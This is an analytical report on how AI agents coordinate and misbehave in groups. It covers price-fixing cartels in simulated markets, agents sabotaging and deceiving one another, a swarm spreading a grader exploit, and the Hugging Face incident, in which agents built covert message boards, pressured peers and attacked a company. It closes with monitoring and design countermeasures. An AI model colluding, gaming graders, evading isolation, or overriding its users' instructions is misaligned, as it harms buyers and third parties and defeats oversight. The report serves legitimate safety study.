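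By the calculation above, advice to value the long term should make a floor easier to sustain, but the five runs with that advice produced no collusion. A prompt that advises patience may not give an agent the corresponding δ. With only five runs per prompt, the differences could also be due to chance. Huang and colleagues say that sellers can drift into collusion without explicit coordination channels, but their sellers had a channel, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have colluded without one.

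The same study looked at conformity, in which agents agree although none benefits from it. In group deliberations, the majority tended to prevail even when the agent moderating the discussion had initially opposed it. Agents also abandoned plans that met the required standards when a supposed authority favoured something else. An overseer who sees only a unanimous decision can't tell conformity from collusion. One way to distinguish them would be to rerun the task with no benefit from agreeing, since colluding agents would then have less reason to agree.

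### Sellers that can only see prices

Anthropic also removed every direct channel between the agents, but they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers of identical goods also match one another's prices, at a level close to cost. Knowing how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price would show whether the agents colluded.

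Sellers can raise prices together without talking because a listed price is also a message. Suppose all three sellers in the example charge 12 and earn 20 each. If one of them lists 15, it sells nothing that round and loses the 20 it would have earned. If the others follow, it earns 50 in the next round instead of 20, which more than makes up for the loss. If they don't, it can go back to 12. Listing 15 is more credible than promising to, because a seller that only wanted to trick the others into raising their prices would not give up its own sales first.

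Simpler programs colluded on prices before language models did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), independent programs that learn prices by trial and error in simulations can also settle above the competitive price without communicating, and the stability of this result depends on timing and on what each program can observe.

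*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested language-model sellers and found that collusion became much weaker in groups of more than three. The table compares its results with the weight on the future that the simple model requires, although the two markets are not identical.

| Number of patient sellers | Weight needed in the simple model | Price increase in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
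| 2 | 1/2 | 22% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 36% |
| 4 | 3/4 | 11% |
| 5 | 4/5 | 3% |

The fall from three sellers to five fits the model, but the rise from two to three does not. Arithmetic mistakes probably don't explain the high prices, because the agents could calculate both the competitive and monopoly prices to within 5%. Pairing language models with programs that learned by trial and error prevented sustained collusion. The programs could not interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate on price, and both kinds of seller moved towards competitive pricing.

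In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4, now an old model, chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive equilibrium. The paper calls this intentional tacit collusion, arguing that firms that invested optimally could also have found the equilibrium level of production. But the best investment was 20% in 99.8% of decisions, so a firm could almost always get it right by repeating one number. Finding the best level of production is harder because it depends on what four rivals do.

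### What a ban on messages would achieve

An operator could respond to the private price-fixing in Anthropic's game by closing the channel the sellers used to communicate. This would make it harder for them to agree on a price floor and divide the market. They would still have the same incentive to undercut one another, and they could still watch one another's prices.

A ban would also remove evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes open discussion of strategy as the most detectable form of collusion, because a monitor can read it. The alternatives are tacit collusion, in which agents converge by observing one another's actions, and hidden signalling, in which they encode messages in their wording, their bids or the timing of their actions. If a ban pushed agents towards either, the transcripts would look better, but buyers might not benefit.

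Limiting what sellers can see might do more to weaken a floor. In the example, a seller that cuts its price earns 150 once if rivals learn of the cut immediately, but twice if they learn of it a round late. The delay raises the weight needed to keep the floor from 2/3 to about 82%. But buyers need to see prices to find the cheapest seller, so hiding prices from everyone could also weaken competition.

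A general ban on communication between agents would be a mistake where they need to talk to avoid harming each other. An operator therefore has to consider what agents are coordinating about, as well as whether they can communicate.

### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, gives models more freedom than a pricing game. The models run competing vending machines and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five runs with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable proposed fixing prices, and Opus accepted such proposals. GPT-5.5 never accepted one, although it had joined cartels in an earlier test against Claude Opus 4.7.

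In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. Andon Labs found that email volume didn't fully explain the difference, because Fable still wrote about coordination more than twice as often as Opus after adjusting for the total number of emails.

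Fable was willing to collude but still finished behind both rivals in the Arena. It colluded despite recognising that price-fixing was wrong. In one run, it ruled out the practice as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pact that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs notes that Fable often justified its behaviour by pointing out that the customers were simulated. If this made Fable more willing to collude, the test may overstate how readily it would do so against real buyers, though an agent in a real market could also wrongly conclude that its customers were simulated.

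Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier Claude models. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the lying, cartels and threats seen in earlier models disappeared when Anthropic left certain training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' results contradict this for cartels, which Opus 4.8 still sometimes joined.

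In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street. They could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sol's behaviour closely matched the undercutting in the pricing example. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. If buyers always chose the cheapest machine, Sol would have taken all of its rivals' sales by giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin.

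Opus 5 was a worse offender than Sol. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. A good overall score on such an audit evidently doesn't rule out bad conduct towards rivals in a simulated market.

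However, the number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm. A seller that breaks a price agreement deceives the other sellers, but it also lowers the price for buyers. Buyers would be worse off if all three sellers kept their promise to charge $2.15. Reliability is a virtue in an agent only if its operator and the other people affected could accept the agreement it keeps.

### Queues, allies and the agent left out

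The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had no way to propose that they all slow down, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. An agent that slowed down alone would probably have lost its chances to the others, so each had a reason to keep sending. An agreement to send fewer requests would have had the same form as a price floor, but it could have helped both the agents and the system's owner.

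Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on their prompts, their motives and how inclined the model is to collaborate. Anthropic reports no run with a forum, so the experiment doesn't measure how much talking would have helped. The figures also come from a single run, which may be extreme.

Huang and colleagues studied a queue in which agents could help one another. Agents A, B and C queued in that order for one shared processor, which cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, started with $180, and received $500 for finishing the first stage. An agent that had just finished a stage went to the back of the queue and could move one other agent to the front.

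In four of six trials, agent A used this power after its first stage, and it always chose C. It sometimes described the move as creating an ally, and at other times reasoned that it lost nothing by disrupting its competitors. C often chose A in return, and when the option was free, the processor tended to run A, C, A and C. Both finished their jobs in exactly 20 cheap hours. B had done nothing by then, and its first stage would now have cost $900.

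Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation, and it was unfair to B, which would have earned $500 in the ordinary queue. But the rules left no way for every agent to finish. If the agents had kept to the queue, each would have completed its first stage, using 18 of the cheap hours. None could then have fitted a second stage into the remaining two hours or afforded one at the higher price. The alliance was therefore efficient for the group, raising the number of finished jobs from none to two, the most that 20 cheap hours allow.

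Charging $80 for each use of the option weakened the alliance and reduced the number of recorded monopolisation failures. The processor now ran A, C and then A again, which left four cheap hours. B was next in the queue, but its first stage needed six. B still got nothing, and the processor finished only one job instead of two. This outcome may not count as monopolisation, which the researchers define as a subset of agents using up all the cheap hours. An operator that judged the fee by this measure alone could wrongly conclude that it had helped.

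An alliance can also help an agent for only part of a task. In a conquest game designed to study this, players race to achieve secret objectives and can make non-binding deals in private. The researchers ran more than 1,100 games, some with human players. Language-model agents were significantly more reliable partners than humans and accepted deals without a counteroffer 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for humans. When the researchers wrote new negotiation prompts based on these differences, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. The agents' reliability contrasts with the resource game of Yao and colleagues, in which agents often abandoned their agreements.

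### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can struggle to share a codebase even when they have the same goal. In Anthropic's game-building project, groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running on Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. Agents running on newer models completed most of their changes. Those on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by keeping to their own files, which avoided conflict but meant they hardly worked together. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked together and completed a high share of their changes.

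In another experiment, based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic gave agents incompatible goals. Three copies of the same model shared a machine, and each had to translate a Python program on it into a different language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. They locked one another out, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own work to avoid removal.

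Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model and sorted them by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one stopped taking part, and in a truce if every agent agreed to stand down or use some other method. Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force or never settled, while 98% of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

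The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some, a Mythos agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access and negotiated. A lockout that an agent reverses an hour later could still have interrupted a real service. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster without being better at coordinating.

The agents reached truces when they realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then wrote to one another to explain their goals, removed the harmful code and asked a human to intervene. Such messages are easier to believe than a promise to keep a price high, because an agent that understands the fight will leave the program unusable has a reason to want peace. But all three agents ran on the same model, which may have helped them recognise one another's reasoning. The results don't show whether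 Mythos 5 would do as well with agents from another developer.

The model that was best at making truces also started the cartels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the two models share the same underlying weights and differ in their safeguards. A model that is good at spotting and proposing mutually beneficial deals may use that skill to arrange a truce over a codebase or to fix a price floor, and outsiders are likely to welcome only the truce.

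### Who chooses the contest

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by agreeing among themselves to abide by the result of a tournament, which compared the program's performance in each language. The agents translating it into Go and TypeScript lost, handed control to the Rust agent and abandoned their users' instructions.

The Rust agent chose the contest partly out of self-interest. In its reasoning, it recommended an "objective, verifiable criterion", noted that Rust would probably win, and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". Elsewhere, one agent warned itself not to be seen looking for a favourable metric.

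Such an agent can report only true facts and still influence the decision by choosing what to measure. A test of running speed is likely to favour Rust, while a test of how quickly the program can be built might favour Go, and a test of how easily its code can be shared with a web page might favour TypeScript. If the agents accept any criterion that looks objective, whoever proposes one first can decide the winner. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model gains the same kind of advantage by choosing the investigation.

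The losing agents could have asked whether the Rust agent would have proposed the same test if assigned another language. A more basic objection is that a tournament shows which version performs best, but the agents were in conflict because three users had asked for different things. Those users, or whoever was responsible for the program, might have had good reasons to prefer a slower version. By settling the matter among themselves, the agents ended the sabotage but made a decision that belonged to their users.

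## How requests and ideas spread through shared boards and libraries

The agents that fought over the Python program could settle their conflict with a few notes because there were only three of them. On a board with hundreds of readers, an agent usually can't know who will read its post or what they will do with it. A post gains influence in steps. Another agent sees it and may then cite it, check it, act on it and pass it on. Agents can skip steps, for example by quoting a warning but ignoring it, or by using a tip without mentioning the source.

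Whether an idea dies out depends largely on the last step, when agents that have tried it post about it themselves. Suppose 50 agents read each post about a trick, 20% of them try it, and 10% of those write their own post. Each post leads to 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 new post on average, so interest holds steady. If readers check the trick first and only half as many try it, each post leads to 0.5 new ones and the idea fades. If software publishes every attempt automatically, each post leads to ten. These numbers are invented, but they show that a board's design can matter as much as the agents' willingness to follow one another.

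*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a way to tell whether agents influenced each other or acted alike by coincidence. Agents that managed investments worked in a morning queue, and each saw the shared board as it was when its turn began. An agent that started within a minute of another couldn't see the other's post, but one that started an hour later could. In one test, wording spread between agents, but the researchers detected no effect on trades.

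Some specific plans did spread in that study. On one board, a message on 1 October proposed trimming a position if Brent crude oil fell below $90. By 6 October, nine agents' reasoning included a two-step version with thresholds of $90 and $85. On another board, all ten agents moved their planned selling price for shares in the chipmaker TSMC to between $438 and $442, and eight chose exactly $440. This is weaker evidence of copying, because similar agents might choose the same round number separately.

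### Three agents and a test they cannot pass

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) traced messages through these steps in small teams. Each of the seven programming tasks contained a real bug and a test that no correct fix could pass. An agent could pass the test only by editing it, which its instructions forbade. The "Troy moment" comes when an agent has run out of permitted options and finds another way across a boundary.

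Three agents shared one copy of the code and one board, which began with only a welcome message. They could read and post freely but couldn't see one another's private reasoning. Every event had an identifier, so Zhang could tell whether an agent had only seen a message or had also cited, checked or acted on it.

Agents usually verified a post before acting on it. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out a contradiction. Claude Fable 5.1 checked it independently, then told the others what not to do and reported the problem to a human. Gemini 3.8 Flash checked it again before finishing. Zhang concludes that agents mainly got evidence from the board and did not simply copy the decision of whoever had posted it.

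Citation rates were a poor guide to how well a team used its board. Teams of three Sol agents cited earlier events in 88% to 92% of their posts under one prompt and in only 22% to 27% under another, but they diagnosed the contradiction in four of seven episodes under each prompt.

Teams that mixed the three models diagnosed it in 19 of 21 episodes, compared with 14 of 21 for the Sol teams. If team composition made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 13% of the time. Mixed teams escalated to a human 23 times. The Sol teams did so ten times, all in one episode and all to report a faulty tool. Zhang attributes the difference to the range of behaviour in a mixed team, since Sol often made the diagnosis and Fable often warned the others and escalated. But no team had three Fable agents, so the advantage may come from including Fable rather than from mixing models.

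Zhang also tested how single agents respond to a peer's example. Some agents read that another agent had edited the forbidden test without penalty, while others read that someone had blocked and reversed the edit. No agent edited the test in 104 episodes across all versions of these two conditions. A forged message claiming human permission led to edits in 3 of 52 episodes.

Most of the 104 episodes provide little evidence about how agents respond to example alone, because the prompt included an instruction never to treat a peer's behaviour as authorisation. Agents also made no edits in the 30 episodes without that instruction. However, if 5% of agents were willing to follow a peer's example, a sample of 30 would include none of them about one time in five.

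### A forbidden shortcut in a proof library

A rare response can affect larger groups. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which The Indian Express dates to 3 September 2026, followed 100 agents that could post publicly, message one another directly and read a shared library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The system added each proof the grader accepted to the library. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit.

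In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing its text. The grader accepted the result and the system published it. Agents browsing the library for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out the method and saved it in their notes. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had claimed all 34 remaining problems, at about twice its earlier rate.

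The library passed the shortcut on automatically, so no agent had to decide to share it. Checking didn't slow its spread either, because an agent that tested the method would have found that the grader accepted it, which made it more attractive to any agent willing to cheat. Agents in Zhang's teams checked whether a claim was true, but here they also needed to check whether the method was allowed.

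The Next Web gives the following breakdown of the agents.

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Dismissed the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Objected to the cheating |
| Unaware | 62% | Worked on honest proofs until no problems remained |

Few agents therefore came to use the shortcut. Of the 38 that noticed it, 14 used it, and they needed to claim only two or three problems each to exhaust the supply. Assuming all the whistleblowers refused from the start, 5 of the 29 agents that first refused later gave way.

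The scoring rule put pressure on agents that refused to cheat, because each problem went permanently to whichever agent submitted a proof first. At the new pace, an agent that needed another 40 minutes to finish an honest proof would lose the problem to another agent and earn nothing. As the unclaimed problems ran out, one agent that had switched to cheating wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" If every agent with a valid proof could have earned credit, one agent's cheating would not have taken away another's chance to score.

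Another convert decided that the warning in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff", having seen others cheat without consequences. This was a reasonable inference. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the organisers enforce the rule, and expects them to punish half of all cheats visibly if they do. After it sees three cheats go unpunished, the probability that they enforce the rule is

0.8 × 0.5³ / (0.8 × 0.5³ + 0.2) = 33%.

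The accepted proofs showed that the rule was empty, so nobody had to argue it. They were harder to dismiss than unsupported claims because each one had earned credit.

### Why the objectors could not stop it

The whistleblowers objected without being asked. One of them examined the library and privately told three other agents that the swarm had been swindled. Another confirmed the flaw in a test file but declined to use it, then posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others staged a boycott or asked the organisers to cancel the false credit and reopen the problems.

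The objectors had less than half an hour and could only send messages. Only the organisers could remove a proof or reopen a problem, and they did not read the complaints in the feedback channel until after the run. A boycott left more problems for agents that didn't join it. Public warnings reached only agents that read the board, while the library showed the false proofs to anyone looking for useful ones.

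The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so one unusual agent doesn't explain it. One agent guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test for cheating. The Next Web says the guess was correct, but it also reports that the researchers had set out to study collaboration. An agent that thinks it is in a test may cheat or object more readily than it would in real research. The DeepMind researchers argue for open, monitored channels because the whistleblowers used the same channels through which the shortcut spread.

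### The message board behind the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

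The board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Over the whole period, the investigators' software counted about 37,400 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,300 questions and requests, 6,700 reports of results, and 3,800 messages that coordinated work, for example by claiming a job or asking others to wait.

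Personal mailboxes failed at first on this board but later spread. One agent created a mailbox and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. It told others how to use its mailbox and began receiving messages several hours later. Then a different agent looked at another agent's new mailbox, noted in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention, and created its own. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. By 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

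Work also spread by assignment. The agent that started the board shared its notes with a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. The agents that received these assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

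The coordinator that made these assignments was another agent with the same task as the board's founder, and OpenAI hadn't put it in charge of anyone. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may still have taken such messages as instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that its next step against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

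Agents also developed rules for objecting, but these did not always work. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. In another case, an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and treated silence as permission. Few agents could have even read the message in that time.

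### Recruiters and the case for sacrifice

Some of the agents' joint projects needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own task. The coordinator assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to take part.

The recruiters' main argument was that the volunteer had nothing to lose. Many agents already had the answer to their task but had obtained it in a way they believed the grader would detect and reject. The others called these agents "poisoned". One poisoned agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to postpone it. Another agent told it that it had no score to lose, that the results would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. The poisoned agent was reluctant, but in its reasoning it cited continuity, fairness and the benefit to others, and it appears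 to have gone ahead. A third agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but others persuaded it too.

The argument rested on a mistaken assumption, which the agents had drawn from a paper about the test, that OpenAI's grader would check how they had obtained their answers. According to the investigators, OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the poisoned agents could have submitted their answers for full credit. The first agent passed its belief to the coordinator, which then relied on it when assigning work. Agents checked many technical claims by repeating one another's experiments, but they couldn't easily check a claim about a grader that ran only after they had finished. Agreement among hundreds of agents added little evidence, since they had all relied on the same paper.

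The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, for most of the reading. It made errors that they missed for some time and often accepted the agents' view of events. They warn that it may have made the group seem more impressive and coordinated than it was, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. They also had to estimate the times of most actions. OpenAI set the period of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. But the investigators took no payment and say that, with noted exceptions, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

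The researchers' roughly 1,300 transcripts covered the board well. When they picked 100 messages at random, they found the likely author of 99 among the transcripts. The main figures are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did.

### Contagion or selection

Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some cited the others as a reason. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like contagion, in which agents change what they are willing to do because of what others write or do.

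Anderson offers another explanation. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so messages from others may have helped it justify what it was inclined to do anyway. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 agents would join an attack whatever the others did, and only those 1,000 find the board. Every agent on the board would then join, even if no message changed anyone's mind. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small and probably unusual minority.

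The investigators can't tell from their data how much each explanation contributed, because the transcripts come from agents that used the board or took part in the attack. To measure contagion, they would need to compare these agents with similar ones that had equally difficult tasks and were just as inclined to cheat, but never read a message.

The timing shows that the board did more than gather like-minded agents. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after an agent posted a method that worked, and many of those who joined had been on the board working on other projects. A prior inclination to cheat doesn't explain why they all switched to the attack on the same morning. The agents got a method and a target from the messages, whether or not the messages also made them more willing to take part.

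An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour also suggests that most thought it would serve their own goals. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the grader and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. It tagged only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the tags in detail.

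The sacrifices are harder to explain by selection, because an agent that cheats only to raise its own score has no reason to risk failing for another agent's benefit. The agents' belief that they were poisoned explains some of this, since it made them think they had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries freely when sharing didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators rarely saw agents try to benefit from others' work without contributing.

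Training may account for that. OpenAI trains some models to divide work among subagents and exchange messages through a collaboration tool. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that in rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised ways to collaborate, and that training then reinforced this. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during one training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from training with the tool. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has published a comparison with a model trained without the tool.

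Agents have improvised boards more than once. OpenAI wiped an earlier board in early July without recognising its significance, and agents had a new one within days. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes an abandoned German wiki where thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, traded answers to a timed test. Volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki. Most of the finds are small, and much of the evidence is unconfirmed.

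The strongest evidence is that impossible tasks bring agents to the board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were also more likely to take part.

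An impossible task doesn't by itself make an agent follow its peers. In Zhang's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol never edited the forbidden test after reading about a peer's example. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Zhang's agents had at most 50 turns and could stop or report to a human. Many of OpenAI's agents ran for days, had a lot of budget left and met others that were still trying. The two settings differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

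Agents also objected far less in the Hugging Face incident than in DeepMind's experiment. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned that there was no user to notify. DeepMind's agents had a feedback channel that they believed led to the organisers, though nobody was monitoring it. Selection could also explain some of the difference, since DeepMind gave all 100 agents access to its boards, including those with no inclination to cheat.

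### What agents gain by sharing

Shared messages can also save effort. On the Hugging Face board, one agent tried a risky experiment at another's request and never returned. Within about ten minutes, others had warned everyone not to repeat it. The investigators believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, though these milestones served the agents' attempts to cheat.

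To measure the gains on an authorised task, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code.

| Claude Mythos Preview agents | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
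|---|---|---|---|
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

Effort is measured here in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The group with the forum found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

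The forum may still have helped agents decide where to look. They built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and the group kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. But a single agent that was free to search the whole codebase might also have turned to the easier parts. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum, so it can't show how much of the gain came from their messages.

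The model mattered too, since a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. The task was also easy to share, because an agent that missed a flaw did not affect anyone else's work. When Anthropic's agents had to build a game together, their contributions depended on one another, and the older models abandoned most of their changes even with a forum.

Even in the search for flaws, the forum could not replace independent work. The 45 forum agents missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found with about a quarter as many tokens.

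## What can be done: channels, identity, incentives and monitoring

The boards and libraries that let agents share useful work also spread a cheating method through DeepMind's swarm and helped OpenAI's agents organise an attack. An operator who wants the benefits without the harm can control who writes to whom, what readers learn about a sender, what an agent gains by lying, and who checks the messages. The operator can also train agents to respond differently.

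Anthropic points out that human societies don't depend on everyone being a good judge of truth. Reputation discourages manipulation, and courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents have no equivalents yet, so the evidence for most of these measures comes from incidents and from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Closing channels or recording them

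The most direct measure is to stop agents from writing to one another, which suits tasks that need independent answers. If four agents review the same change to a codebase, their agreement is much weaker evidence once each has read the others' reviews. The operator only needs to block messages until every agent has recorded its review.

DeepMind's researchers oppose isolating agents as a general policy. The Indian Express quotes their claim that taking away agents' legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". They recommend giving agents attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. They think the choice is now between groups of agents that form by accident and groups designed with rules in mind. The Next Web adds that cutting off communication in the researchers' experiment would not have prevented the cheating but would have removed the audit,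 since the objectors found the fraud by reading shared files.

What OpenAI's agents did supports the claim about back-channels. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but they built a new message board within days of losing the old one. Anderson argues that clearing boards also matters because the groups that survive tend to be more covert and persistent. However, he notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these evaluations. The incident therefore doesn't show how well isolation works when someone is watching for attempts to get around it.

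The main argument against open channels is that they also spread harmful behavior. Without DeepMind's shared library, the agent that found the flaw in the grader could still have cheated, but most of the 13 that followed it might never have found the method. A run with 100 isolated agents would show how many find it on their own.

The audit didn't stop the cheating either, because the organisers read the objectors' complaints only after the run. Reading everything in time would also be hard. OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in six days, about eight a minute. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need nearly 600 hours, so in practice software has to do most of the reading.

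Supporters of open channels can reply that if nobody reads the record, the operator should start reading it rather than abolish it. The operator can also slow the channel down. If DeepMind's library had held new proofs back for an hour, objectors would have had more time to raise the alarm before the method spread. The delay would also have slowed honest learning, and cheats could still have shared the method in direct messages.

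### Showing who sent a message

A receiver reads a message differently when it can reliably identify the sender. The agents that fought over a Python program in Anthropic's experiment had no reliable identification. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version report itself as "typescript" in health checks, so that the TypeScript agent's automatic guard would mistake it for the TypeScript version. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote a script to kill rival programs, gave it an innocuous name and labelled it a system health monitor. If each agent had needed to sign its programs with a secret key, the guard could have detected the false "typescript" label. A signature would also have shown who installed the script that killed rival programs, though not what the script did.

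A signature identifies only whoever holds the key. Anderson reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, instances of the model used GitHub accounts that other agents had created, so an account did not always correspond to one agent. An operator could reduce the problem by giving every instance its own short-lived key and linking all the keys to their owner.

A verified peer may still have no authority to give orders. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Opus 4.8* says developers can add system entries to a running conversation, for example to change an agent's permissions, without sending the change as a user's message. The software that connects agents could reserve these entries for the owner and deliver peers' messages as quoted data. A peer's claim that "the owner has approved this" would then appear in the quoted data, where agents shouldn't take instructions.

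Labels like these help only if the model gives them the right weight. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, credentials did not make Claude any better at telling true claims from false ones. Authentication is therefore more dependable when software uses it to refuse an action than when a model treats it as one more reason to comply.

A reputation for honesty should probably belong to an agent's owner, because agents are easy to copy, reset and rename. An allocator might let an unknown owner's agents reserve up to five hours without proof of need, and raise the limit as their claims prove accurate in the job logs. The limit would reduce what a liar could gain by returning under a new name, but honest newcomers would have to wait for larger grants. Reputation should also depend on outcomes rather than ratings by other agents, because colluding agents can easily inflate each other's ratings.

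A record of broken agreements can also help cartels. If sellers could look up who had broken earlier price agreements, they could exclude those sellers from the next one instead of starting a price war that hurts them all. A reputation system should therefore record a breach only if the agents' owners and the rules of the market allow the agreement.

### Changing the rewards and the rules

Knowing who cheated doesn't remove the reason to cheat, such as the first-to-submit rule in DeepMind's experiment. Suppose the cheating agents claimed the remaining 34 problems in random order, at a steady rate over 27 minutes. An honest agent that needed 10 more minutes at the start of that period would have had a 63% chance of finding its problem still open when it finished, and one that needed 20 minutes would have had a 26% chance.

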